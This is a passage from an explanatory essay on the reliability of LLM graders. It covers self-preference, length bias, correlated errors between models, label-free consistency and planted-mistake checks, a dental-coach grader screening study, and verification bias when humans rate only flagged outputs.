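| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 |

Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own company's models, while Haiku marked down its own company's models. Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's models, but it favoured Anthropic's more than any grader favoured its own company's. The voters aren't always right, and a careful grader might differ from them by giving more weight to correctness. But the graders disagree with one another so much that at least some must be treating the companies unequally.

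### Mistakes on questions that the grader can't answer

Roytburg and colleagues' control separates self-preference from ignorance, but a grader's ignorance can also distort a ranking. Krumdick and colleagues found that graders without reference answers were close to chance on questions they had got wrong themselves. When a grader scores its own model's answers, all the mistakes are on those questions. Another model makes some of its mistakes on questions the grader can answer, so the grader catches a larger share of them, and the ranking can favour the grader's own model.

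Suppose a grader can answer 800 of 1,000 questions. On those 800, it passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. On the other 200, it does little better than guessing, passing 80% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones. Here is how it would score four systems.

| System | Right on the 800 | Right on the 200 | True rate | Wrong answers caught | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grader's own model | 800 | 0 | 80% | 25% | 91.0% |
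| An equally good rival | 700 | 100 | 80% | 52.5% | 84.0% |
| A stronger model | 800 | 50 | 85% | 25% | 91.25% |
| A much stronger model | 800 | 150 | 95% | 25% | 91.75% |

The grader's own model scores seven points higher than an equally good rival, although the grader treats all wrong answers to the same question alike. The two stronger models differ by ten points in true accuracy but by only half a point in score, because they differ only on questions where the grader's judgments are little better than chance. Even a slight bias towards one model's style would then determine which of the two ranks higher. Real models don't divide questions this neatly, but a team that uses last year's model to grade this year's best ones faces roughly the same problem.

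Dorner and colleagues show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the same situation, in which a newly released model may be better than its grader, also limits how many human ratings the machine grades can save. Giving the grader a reference answer or policy document reduces the problem.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how often 16 graders changed their verdict when the order of two answers was swapped. Three graders did so at least 2.4 times as often on the difficult pairs of JudgeBench as on an older chat test. Two stronger graders, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so less often on the difficult pairs, though a consistent verdict can still be wrong.

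### Length and style

A grader can also favour a system whose answers it doesn't recognise. Tripathi and colleagues flipped many verdicts by making the losing answer wordier, more assertive or more flattering. If one version of the assistant normally writes that way, it has that advantage on every question.

Suppose both of the support team's versions are right 80% of the time, whether their answers are long or short. The grader passes 95% of right answers, 50% of long wrong answers and 25% of short wrong ones. It therefore passes 86% of all long answers and 81% of all short ones, whichever version wrote them. If 20% of A's answers and 80% of B's are long, A scores 82% and B scores 85%. Those are the scores the team saw at the start, and B leads only because more of its answers are long.

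Graders differ in their biases. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a bias towards longer answers in three graders but not in a fourth, Skywork, and warns that choosing a grader by its overall agreement with people can hide such differences. The rubric can also favour one system over another. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of marketing ideas, notes that a grading prompt that rewards clarity, brevity and structure will favour models like OpenAI's o3. That may be fair if a company wants clear, brief answers, but not if it wants original ones.

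### Accurate verdicts and accurate rankings

A grader's accuracy on single answers doesn't show whether its errors favour some systems over others, so its rankings need a separate test. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested the rankings from 48 grader set-ups. These were ten language models, each prompted in four ways, and eight reward models, which are trained to give an answer a single quality score. Each set-up scored 63 systems' answers to 500 instructions, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's human ranking. The closest match came from Qwen2.5 72B, using a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". Its Kendall's τ was 0.83, which is equivalent to reversing about one pair of systems in twelve.

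Set-ups that did better on RewardBench, a test of individual verdicts, weren't always better at ranking systems, although differences in prompts may partly explain this. Graders tended to rank systems less well when their bias varied more from system to system (r = −0.56), and better when they exaggerated the gaps between systems (r = 0.55). Llama 3.1 405B, for example, exaggerated the gaps by giving win rates above 90% to systems that people preferred about 80% of the time. Most graders overrated Athene-70B, often ranking it first, and underrated an early GPT-4, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38th among the graders. Some set-ups showed self-preference, but not consistently. All these graders date from 2024 or earlier.

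*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* gives results for current models. Its nine systems form 36 pairs.

| Grader | κ with voters on single verdicts | τ with the voters' ranking | Pairs of systems reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

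Haiku put 34 of the 36 pairs in the right order despite a kappa of 0.27, which would normally disqualify a grader. Its kappa is low partly because each verdict is compared with a single user's vote, which is noisy, and this noise averages out over many votes. The graders with the highest kappas did rank best here, so accuracy on single verdicts has some bearing on ranking, but it isn't enough to predict how good the ranking will be.

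More verdicts didn't make the weaker graders reliable. The study looked at 23 pairs of systems where voters clearly preferred one over the other. With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite each reliably reproduced the voters' preference on 22 of the pairs. Luna failed to do so on 16, even with the largest samples tested, up to 100 verdicts. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so it might have done better with a different setting.

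A grader can also get a high τ because the comparisons were easy. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) object that researchers usually establish a grader's reliability on systems that differ more in ability than those compared during model development. A grader could rank 63 widely spaced systems well and still be unable to tell whether the support team's three-point gap is real. Subjective tasks are harder still. In *Creativity Benchmark*, the rank correlation between graders and people was typically no higher than 0.35, and changing the grader often reordered the models.

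### When the team keeps the highest score

A team that tries many drafts of a prompt and keeps the one with the best score is selecting for both good answers and mistakes that the grader misses. Suppose the drafts' true rates have a standard deviation of two points, and the grader's bias also varies between drafts with a standard deviation of two points, unrelated to quality. With 20 drafts and enough questions to make random error negligible, the winner will on average score 5.3 points above the mean draft, with half of that lead coming from the grader's bias. The table shows how the result changes with these numbers, assuming that quality and bias are normally distributed.

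| Drafts tried | Spread of true rates | Spread of the grader's bias | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's real lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 points | 2 points | 5.3 points | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 2 points | 2 points | 7.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 2 points | 4 points | 8.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 20 | 0.5 points | 2 points | 3.8 points | 0.2 points |

Selection still helps in every row, so trying several drafts is still worthwhile. But the apparent lead is always too large, and in the last row, where the drafts are about equally good, it is almost entirely bias. Drafts are likely to be this close late in a project, after the team has made the obvious improvements. The same applies to choosing among models. A developer who knows what the grader favours can also inflate the score deliberately.

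Testing the winner on new questions with the same grader removes any luck from the first set but not the grader's bias. If a second grader's biases are unrelated to the first's, its score for the winner will give a fair estimate of the lead. People can also rate a sample of the winner's answers alongside answers from an ordinary draft.

### What the defences achieve

The most common advice is to use a grader from another model family. Using a different model from the same family may not be enough, since Philipp and colleagues mostly found that graders also favoured other models in their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites work in which graders favoured models that behave like them. Using a different company's grader removes the obvious conflict of interest, but that grader can still be more biased than one from the same company, as Luna's preference for Anthropic's models shows.

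A team can also require graders from two companies to agree. On the 23 clear pairs in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Luna alone reached a statistically significant conclusion on 14, and only seven of those matched the voters. When Haiku or Flash-Lite also had to agree, eight conclusions remained and seven matched the voters, but the other 15 pairs had no conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched the voters on 22 pairs and made the same mistake on the last, so requiring those two to agree didn't change the results.

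Hiding the systems' names is easy and prevents one kind of bias, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* reports that authorship labels shift scores in both directions. But the style of the text remains visible, and the five graders in the Chatbot Arena study each favoured at least one company's models by 9 points or more, even though they were not shown any names. Asking the grader to reason before its verdict is also an unreliable remedy. Chen and colleagues reported that it reduced self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects with their control applied, and Qwen models often showed more self-preference.

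Length control means comparing answers of similar length. In the support team's example, A and B both score 86% on long answers and 81% on short ones, so B's three-point lead disappears. But length control can hide a real advantage when longer answers are better. The same scores would appear if the grader treated all lengths alike (q1 = 0.95, q0 = 0.70) and 86% of long answers and 78% of short ones were right. B would then be better because it writes more. The scores fit either grader bias or a real difference in quality, but a person who reads a few dozen answers of each kind could see whether the longer ones contain more correct steps or only more words.

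Scoring each criterion separately makes a style preference visible. If B leads on tone and trails on correctness, the team can decide which matters. *Creativity Benchmark* recommends publishing such scores along with the ranking. Separate scoring may reduce accuracy, because Dev and colleagues got lower error from one prompt containing the whole rubric than from separate prompts for each criterion. One prompt that returns a score for every criterion might avoid this, although their experiment doesn't show whether it would.

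### Comparing a system with its earlier self

Suppose the support team adds a new refund policy to version A's documents and changes nothing else. The answers before and after come from the same model, with the same voice and about the same length. If the grader scores that model's style too highly, it overrates both sets equally, and most of the bias cancels. When the team compares two vendors, the model family, the style and the questions each system gets wrong all differ. Premise 3 is therefore much more plausible for the before-and-after comparison, and Vossler and colleagues' proof that constant grader behaviour preserves the order of pass-or-fail scores is more likely to apply.

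The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. The rival from the earlier table was right 80% of the time and scored 84.0%. If its developers fix 100 mistakes, its true rate rises to 90%. Its score rises to 91.5% if all the fixes are on questions the grader can answer, but only to 84.5% if they are all on the other questions.

When a team compares an assistant before and after a change, the grader's errors may differ between the two versions if the change replaces the underlying model or tells the assistant to write longer or warmer answers. The team can check for this by comparing the length and format of answers before and after. The comparison is also unreliable if the team chose the change from many candidates because it had the best score, since the grader's errors may have raised that score. To compare vendors, the team needs human ratings of answers from each one,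 since error rates measured on one vendor's answers may not hold for another's.

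## Checks on a grader that need no human labels

Before anyone has rated an answer, the support team can compare its grader with other graders, have it grade the same answers twice, or give it answers with deliberately added mistakes. Each check can expose a bad grader in an afternoon, but a grader that passes all of them may still be wrong about a large share of answers.

### What agreement between graders implies

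Suppose three graders mark the same answers correct or incorrect. Each is right with probability p, whether or not the answer is correct, and their mistakes are independent. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is a = p² + (1 − p)². If each is right 80% of the time, any two agree on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of answers.

The team can also infer the graders' accuracy p from their agreement rate a, without any human ratings, using p = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. An agreement rate of 68% gives an accuracy of 80%. An accuracy of 20% would produce the same agreement rate, so the team has to assume that the graders beat chance.

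If the graders differ in accuracy, the team needs the agreement rates for all three pairs. For a grader with accuracy p, let d = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect grader. If a pair agrees at rate a, then 2a − 1 equals the product of the two graders' values of d. The three pairs give three equations for three unknowns. For example, if the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of answers, the graders are 90%, 80% and 70% accurate.

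The same idea works when sensitivity and specificity differ. Three pass-or-fail graders can produce eight patterns of verdicts on an answer. The shares of these patterns add up to 100%, so they supply seven independent numbers, as many as there are unknowns (the true rate and two error rates for each grader). Dawid and Skene published the classic method for estimating error rates this way in 1979. If the graders' mistakes are independent, their verdicts on individual answers can determine the true rate, which overall scores can't do however many graders the team adds.

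Now suppose the three graders' errors aren't independent. All three fail on the same 20% of answers, perhaps because those answers describe a menu that the company has removed. On the rest, each grader is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others.

| | Independent mistakes | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy of each grader | 80% | 70% |
| Agreement between two graders | 68% | 82.5% |
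| Accuracy inferred from agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote | 90% | 77% |
| Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 1.5% | 27% |

The graders with the blind spot are less accurate but look much better, because their shared errors count as agreement. More than a quarter of their unanimous verdicts are wrong, so unanimity is also a poor sign that a verdict is right.

The team couldn't detect this from the verdicts. If the graders had all been right about that 20% instead of all wrong, the team would see the same verdicts, and the graders' accuracy would be 90%. Only someone who knows the right answers can tell the two cases apart. Adding more graders that are wrong about the same 20% wouldn't help, because the majority vote would still be right at most 80% of the time.

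### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

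When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company. Accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies. On the smaller leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed about two points more often than otherwise similar pairs, while raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation added more than five points. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. The paper reports that *Great Models Think Alike* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A team that picks the three best graders from three companies may therefore find that their errors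 are less independent than it expected.

In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed 160 of the roughly 12,000 questions in the MMLU-Pro test. If each model had failed half the questions independently, we would expect practically no questions that all 37 failed. On one question, all 37 chose the same one of nine wrong answers. Some of these shared failures may come from errors in the answer key, which would make good models appear to make the same mistake.

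*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the 15 models had each been right 70% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would have been right on 95% of questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

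These studies tested models answering questions, not grading. The figures reported for SciIntBench, the research-integrity test, give a rough check on actual graders. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each matched the human majority on about 91% of responses. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have agreed with each other on at most 84%, but they agreed on 96.3%. A team that had only that agreement rate and assumed independent mistakes would have inferred that both graders were about 98% accurate. Some of the shared mistakes may really be the human raters' mistakes, and the two graders' agreement rate may cover a different set of responses, but a 12-point gap is hard to explain if the graders made mistakes independently.

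Researchers sometimes present agreement between graders as evidence that the grading is sound. In *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), four models graded answers from 23 models, including the graders themselves, to 74 questions from Brazilian examinations for judges. The graders' rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.984, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. The paper says this validates the method, but its limitations section accepts that graders can agree and still be wrong, and that all of them may reward long or formal answers.

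The ranking was also easy to agree on because the 23 models' average scores ranged from 1.8 to 7.0 out of 10. With that spread, four graders could agree on the order even if each had serious faults. They agreed less on the scores themselves. GPT-5.1 gave the top model 6.45 and Gemini 3 Pro gave it 7.43, although both used the examiners' official rubrics.

### Giving the better graders more weight

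*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to give better graders more weight without using human labels. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a quality s and sets the probability that answer i beats answer j at 1/(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)). The paper's version, BT-σ, divides the difference in quality by a number σ that varies between graders. A grader with a small σ has clear preferences that fit a single ranking. A large σ pushes a grader's predicted preferences towards 50–50, so its comparisons have less influence. Fitting the model to all the graders' comparisons estimates the qualities and the values of σ together.

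In a test on news summaries with eight small open models as graders, averaging the graders' preferences gave a rank correlation with human scores of 0.45. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model raised it to 0.49, and BT-σ raised it to 0.51. The best single grader, Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.50 with the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, so combining all eight graders did barely better than using the best one. Combining them is still useful to a team that has no labels and doesn't know which grader is best. All eight graders date from 2024 or earlier, and the method needs the probabilities a model assigns to its words, which many commercial models don't provide.

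The weights mostly reward consistency. A grader's estimated reliability correlated at 0.90 with how rarely it contradicted itself and at 0.72 with how well its rankings matched people's. Qian and colleagues acknowledge the main danger, which is that if most of the graders are consistent but share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, that bias will remain in the final ranking. They write that without labels, nobody can distinguish a consistent, biased majority from a correct minority.

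### Asking the same question twice

A team can also test a single grader for consistency. Suppose the support team grades its 1,000 answers twice and 80 verdicts change. One of the two verdicts on each of those 80 answers must be wrong, so the grader made at least 80 mistakes in 2,000 verdicts, an average error rate of at least 4%.

But the test gives only a minimum for the number of mistakes. If the support grader's 100 mistakes on A's answers were the same every time, repeat runs would show no changes. A team can remove most of the changes by grading each answer several times and taking the majority verdict, but those 100 mistakes would remain.

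When a grader compares two answers, the team can swap their order and check whether the grader still picks the same one. The team can also look for loops, in which the grader prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Sage, a test built from these two checks. It has 650 questions with six answers each. For each question, the grader compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts. Sage counts the pairs for which swapping the order changes the result. It also calculates the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

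That smallest number also sets a minimum error rate, because verdicts that contradict one another can't all be right. The easier version of Sage uses answers from six models of very different strength, and the harder version uses six answers from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Grader | Pairs that change with order, easier version | Pairs that change with order, harder version | Minimum share of wrong verdicts, harder version |
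|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% | 14% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% | 22% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 50% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% | 30% |
| People | 15% | 33% | 22% |

The paper's abstract says that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are inconsistent on nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, but the paper's detailed results support this only for Gemini. The figures for people come from a sample of 50 questions, and different people judged the two orders, so the figures include ordinary disagreement between people. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest of the 13 general-purpose graders tested, and no Sage results have been reported for the models that have replaced it.

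Nearly all the contradictions came from swapping the order of the two outputs. For GPT-5-Chat, an average of 6.7 verdicts per question would have to change to remove the contradictions, and order alone accounts for 6.5 of them. A team with little time can therefore skip the search for loops and run each comparison in both orders.

Feng and colleagues argue that Sage can also substitute for an accuracy test. Across the 13 graders, inconsistency scores had a rank correlation of nearly 0.9 with error rates on RewardBench 2, a test with known answers. That makes Sage useful for choosing which graders to try first. But the 13 ranged from a small Llama model to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and weak models tend to be worse at everything. A high correlation across such a group therefore doesn't show that any one consistent grader is accurate.

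It is easy to invent graders that would pass these tests without being any good.

| A grader that | Repeat runs | Swapped order | Search for loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Always picks the first answer | Passes | Fails | Passes if the order never varies |
| Always picks the longer answer | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Real graders can have a milder form of the same problem. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a September 2026 study by Tiwari in which two small graders gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's scores.

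A grader may also pass one consistency test and fail another. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent when Feng and colleagues swapped the order of two answers. But on the harder version of Sage, its direct comparisons matched its separate scores for the same answers only 33% of the time. Tied scores could explain much of the mismatch.

Making a grader more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. A fixed rubric stops a grader from changing its standard between pairs, but the standard may still be wrong. When graders in the Sage study wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair, their inconsistency across answer orders fell by 16%. But in RubricBench, rubrics that graders wrote for themselves only slightly improved their agreement with people.

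### Planting mistakes

The team can test whether a grader detects mistakes by adding them to correct answers. It could take 100 answers that follow the company's policy, change one step in each so that it breaks the policy, and count how many the grader fails. Nobody has to rate the altered answers, because the team knows what it changed. If the grader fails only 30, it is too lenient for the team to use its pass rate as an estimate of how many answers follow the policy.

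The team also needs edits that shouldn't matter, such as putting the same steps in a table. Without them, a grader could catch all the planted mistakes by failing every edited answer. The planted mistakes are still needed because a grader that passes everything would also pass every harmless edit. To pass the test, a grader must change its verdict for the mistakes but not for the harmless edits.

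*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven graders in this way. The graders had to judge whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. One kind of edit widened the claim, for example from "in this basin" to "in all basins". Another made it more certain by removing words like "may" or adding words like "substantially". Harmless edits changed the formatting, register or clause order.

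The researchers set each grader's threshold so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the graders kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that changed the meaning. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best on those edits, at 56%, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, at 9%. The graders changed their verdict more often when an edit made a claim wider (38%) than when it made a claim more certain (26%), and they did so only 21% of the time when an edit removed a hedge.

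All seven graders would have scored highly on a test of stability alone. Most were small, inexpensive models, and the study included none of today's strongest ones. Some may also have detected a change that their scale was too coarse to show.

The study also shows that planting a mistake doesn't guarantee a correct label. A model wrote the edits, a second model checked them, and three people judged every pair without knowing which sentence was the edit. They confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the meaning, but only 96 of the 190 meant to be harmless. The model had padded some sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which added claims. People also disagreed about whether describing something more precisely changes what a sentence claims.

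The support team has an easier task, because it can check most edits against its policy. If refunds take five days under the policy, "14 days" is wrong. But the staff might accept "about a week", so someone who knows the job should review the planted mistakes before the team uses them.

### Correct labels that test nothing

Suppose the team takes a shortcut, using 100 of the assistant's best answers as good examples and asking a model to write 100 wrong answers as bad ones. Every label is correct, but the wrong answers happen to be shorter and contain no links, so a grader that fails all short answers gets a perfect score. The test then measures whether the grader can recognise how the examples were made.

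Chen and colleagues describe such labels as inherited from an item's provenance, because they depend on how someone produced the item, not on anyone reading it. They tested these labels with simple programs that looked only at surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. On one set of scientific texts with inherited labels, one of these programs picked the preferred text in 99.6% of 5,078 pairs. A grader could therefore score 99% on that set whether or not it understood the claims.

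Well-known public tests have a weaker form of the same fault. The programs chose the preferred answer in 62.4% of pairs on RewardBench and 54.7% on RM-Bench, where guessing would give 50%. RewardBench overcorrects for the advantage of choosing long answers, so choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench does better because it shows every pair in three styles.

Inherited labels can't be the whole explanation, though. The highest figure among the public sets, 67.4%, was on MT-Bench, whose labels are votes by people who read the answers. Chen and colleagues couldn't tell whether surface features correlate with quality there or the voters were partly judging by length.

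They suggest comparing how often the best surface-only program matches the labels with how often people do. If people match the labels 95% of the time and a program that counts words matches them 93% of the time, a good grader has only two points of room to outperform the program. The support team can run a crude version of this check in a spreadsheet by sorting its examples by length and seeing whether the planted mistakes cluster at one end. Small edits to existing answers leave fewer surface clues than answers written from scratch.

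A test with known good answers can have the same weakness. Pires and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the official rubrics for all 74 Magis-Bench questions and had it write answers to match. Their four graders gave these answers an average of 9.96 out of 10, compared with 6.97 for the best ordinary model. Pires and colleagues conclude that the graders can tell excellent answers from typical ones. The test does show that the graders reward answers that cover every point in the rubric. But such answers probably repeat much of the rubric's wording, and the test includes no fluent answers with subtle legal errors, which a lenient grader would miss.

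The support team could also use planted mistakes to test whether the grader treats two versions alike, by putting the same 100 mistakes into answers in A's style and answers in B's style. If the grader caught 80 in A's and 60 in B's, the difference would be 20 points, with a margin of error of about 12, which would be evidence against premise 3. Equal results would be weaker evidence for the premise, because each version may make real mistakes of a kind the team didn't plant.

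### Screening graders for a dental coach

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* combines several of these checks in one pipeline. The researchers are building an assistant that coaches dental hygiene students, and they wanted to choose a model for it and a grader to test it before asking experts to spend time on either. They trained two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on scenarios and feedback that Claude Sonnet 5 had written and no expert had checked. Both trained models responded to 200 new scenarios. Of the five graders, three ran on the researchers' own machines (Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-31B and Granite-4.2-30B) and two were commercial models (Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol).

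In stage 1, the researchers chose seven metrics: correctness, completeness, faithfulness to the scenario, hallucination, relevance, instruction following and safety. They kept a metric only if a rubric could define it, and used code for checks against known facts. For correctness and completeness, the graders also saw Claude's unchecked feedback as a reference answer.

Stage 2 was an audit of the raw scores. 8% of Qwen3.8-27B's scores weren't on the scale, and Gemma failed to return 137 of its 8,400 scores. GPT-6.1 Sol gave every response full marks for instruction following in four of the six training set-ups, so that metric couldn't distinguish between the responses.

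The audit also found accidental errors that served the same purpose as planted ones. In 35 responses, the Qwen coach ran on until it hit the length limit, and nearly all of these ended in repeated, irrelevant or invented text. The Granite grader gave the 35 responses an average of 0.936 for correctness, compared with 0.935 for the coach's other responses in the same set-ups. GPT-6.1 Sol rated them slightly more complete than the others. The team could tell without an expert that both results were bad.

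Stage 3 compared the local graders with the two commercial ones. The researchers used the correlation between the commercial graders' scores as a baseline, then checked whether each local grader's average correlation with the commercial pair was clearly lower. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma were "not distinguishable" from the baseline on six of the seven metrics. Granite met that standard on only one, so the researchers dropped it. They set the pass mark of four metrics after seeing the results, but any pass mark from two to six would have led to the same choice.

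In Stage 4, the researchers looked for bias in the graders. No grader met their criterion for self-preference, but in the main set-up GPT-6.1 Sol flagged hallucinations in 39% of the Qwen coach's responses, while the other four graders flagged between 4.5% and 20%. Across the 400 responses from the two coaches, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39 that no other grader did. It may be flagging responses that contain no hallucination, or it may be catching hallucinations that the others miss. A majority vote would dismiss all 39, and the researchers sensibly plan to have experts read them.

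In stage 5, they asked whether the choice of coach depended on the grader. They would call one coach better on a metric only if both remaining local graders and at least one commercial grader found a clear difference in its favour, and no grader found the opposite. No metric met this rule. The Granite coach scored higher in 29 of the 35 combinations of grader and metric, or 26 if the run-on responses are left out. If the 35 results were independent coin tosses, Granite would lead in 29 or more about once in 17,000 tries. But all five graders scored the same responses, so one coach's luck on a few scenarios could change many of the 35 results at once.

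The researchers chose the Granite coach for expert review to break a tie, partly because it had produced no run-on responses. They describe the choice as a tentative preference. In stage 6, experts would grade responses without seeing the machine scores, but that stage hasn't happened, so nobody knows whether any of the five machine graders can recognise good coaching.

### Why "not distinguishable" doesn't mean equivalent

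A grader passed stage 3 on a metric if the 95% interval for its difference from the baseline included zero. That can happen because the difference is small or because the data are too noisy to show a large one, so passing isn't evidence of equivalence, as the researchers acknowledge.

| Metric | Baseline correlation | Qwen3.8-27B, difference from baseline | Gemma-4-31B, difference from baseline |
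|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.58 | +0.04 (−0.03 to +0.10) | −0.09 (−0.17 to −0.01) |
| Completeness | 0.52 | +0.02 (−0.06 to +0.09) | −0.04 (−0.12 to +0.04) |
| Faithfulness | 0.49 | −0.02 (−0.12 to +0.07) | 0.00 (−0.09 to +0.09) |
| Relevance | 0.56 | −0.10 (−0.28 to +0.06) | −0.16 (−0.36 to +0.01) |
| Instruction following | 0.50 | −0.40 (−0.53 to −0.26) | +0.01 (−0.18 to +0.17) |
| Safety | 0.34 | −0.03 (−0.14 to +0.08) | +0.04 (−0.07 to +0.14) |
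| Hallucination | 0.51 | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.01) | −0.10 (−0.21 to +0.01) |

Gemma fell short of the baseline by 0.09 on correctness and 0.16 on relevance. It failed on correctness but passed on relevance, despite the larger shortfall, because the interval for relevance was wider. Its true correlation on relevance could be as low as 0.20, compared with a baseline of 0.56.

The rule is also easier to pass with less data. With a quarter as many responses, the intervals would be about twice as wide. Gemma's interval for correctness would then run from about −0.25 to +0.08, and the grader would pass on all seven metrics.

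To show that two graders are equivalent for practical purposes, a team has to decide beforehand how large a shortfall it would accept, then check that the whole interval stays within that limit. With a limit of 0.10 below the baseline correlation, Qwen3.8-27B would have passed on two metrics (correctness and completeness), and Gemma on two others (faithfulness and safety). Each had passed on six under the original rule.

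Even true equivalence would show only that a local grader resembles the commercial ones. On safety, the two commercial graders had a correlation of just 0.34, so matching them is a low standard. On a metric where both miss the same problems, a local grader could match the baseline by missing those problems too.

The same statistical problem could affect stage 6. The researchers propose to keep a grader if its agreement with experts isn't distinguishable from the experts' agreement with one another. With only a few dozen expert ratings, a poor grader could easily pass that test. It would be safer to decide first how far the grader's agreement may fall below the experts', and then collect enough ratings to detect a larger gap.

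## How to collect the human ratings that follow

No label-free check can show how often a grader is wrong, so the argument depends heavily on premise 5. The first half of that premise is that later human ratings can expose the grader's errors. They won't do so automatically, because the machine grades already exist when people start rating and can influence which outputs people read and what they say about them.

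### Reading only what the grader flagged

Suppose a grader searches 1,000 answers for invented policies and flags 100. Staff read those 100 and confirm 80, so 80% of the flags are correct. Nobody reads the other 900 answers, 45 of which also contain an invented policy.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Invented policy** | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| **No invented policy** | 20 | 855 | 875 |
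| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The grader found 80 of the 125 failures (64%). Staff couldn't have known this because they saw only the first column, which would look the same whether the grader had missed no failures or 500.

Checking only the flagged outputs can make an estimate worse. The failure rate is 10% by the raw score, and the true rate is 12.5%. Once staff have cleared the 20 false alarms, the team will report 8%. The staff's verdicts are all correct, but they checked only outputs where a correction could lower the estimate. Medical researchers call this verification bias, and it arises in their field when only patients who test positive get the definitive examination.

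The remedy is to rate a random sample from each group. If staff rate 50 of the flagged answers and 180 of the others, they should find about 40 failures in the first sample and nine in the second. Each rating in the first sample stands for two answers and each in the second for five, so the estimate is 40 × 2 + 9 × 5 = 125 failures, which is correct. Without these weights, the team would calculate a failure rate of 49 in 230, or 21%, and would think that the grader had caught 40 of 49 failures, or 82%.

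The second sample matters most and gives the least certain estimate. Nine failures in 180 answers are consistent with about 25 to 80 failures among the 900, so the grader may have found anywhere from half to three quarters of all failures.

The sample also has to cover every system the team wants to compare. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) tested whether three models give different advice to people whose names suggest a different gender or social class. Two graders scored the advice, and people checked a random 5% of it, spread across topics and types of name. But all 198 checked responses came from one model, GPT-4o mini. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't established how reliable the graders are on the other two.

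### What happens when raters see the grades

Showing staff the grader's verdict and asking whether they agree risks anchoring, even if it seems efficient. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, especially if it is plausible.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured anchoring in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The main task used 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about vaccination and COVID-19. Five people read each quote and chose which of 20 labels applied, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Some saw only the quote, while others also saw labels a model had suggested. A label counted if at least three of the five chose it.

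People who saw no suggestions chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned, while people who saw those labels as suggestions chose 81% to 87%, depending on the display. The share stayed in that range even when people were told that the suggestions came from AI.

The researchers then scored the models against both sets of human labels using F1. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it found.

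| Human labels used as the standard | GPT-4's F1 | Llama 3.1 70B's F1 |
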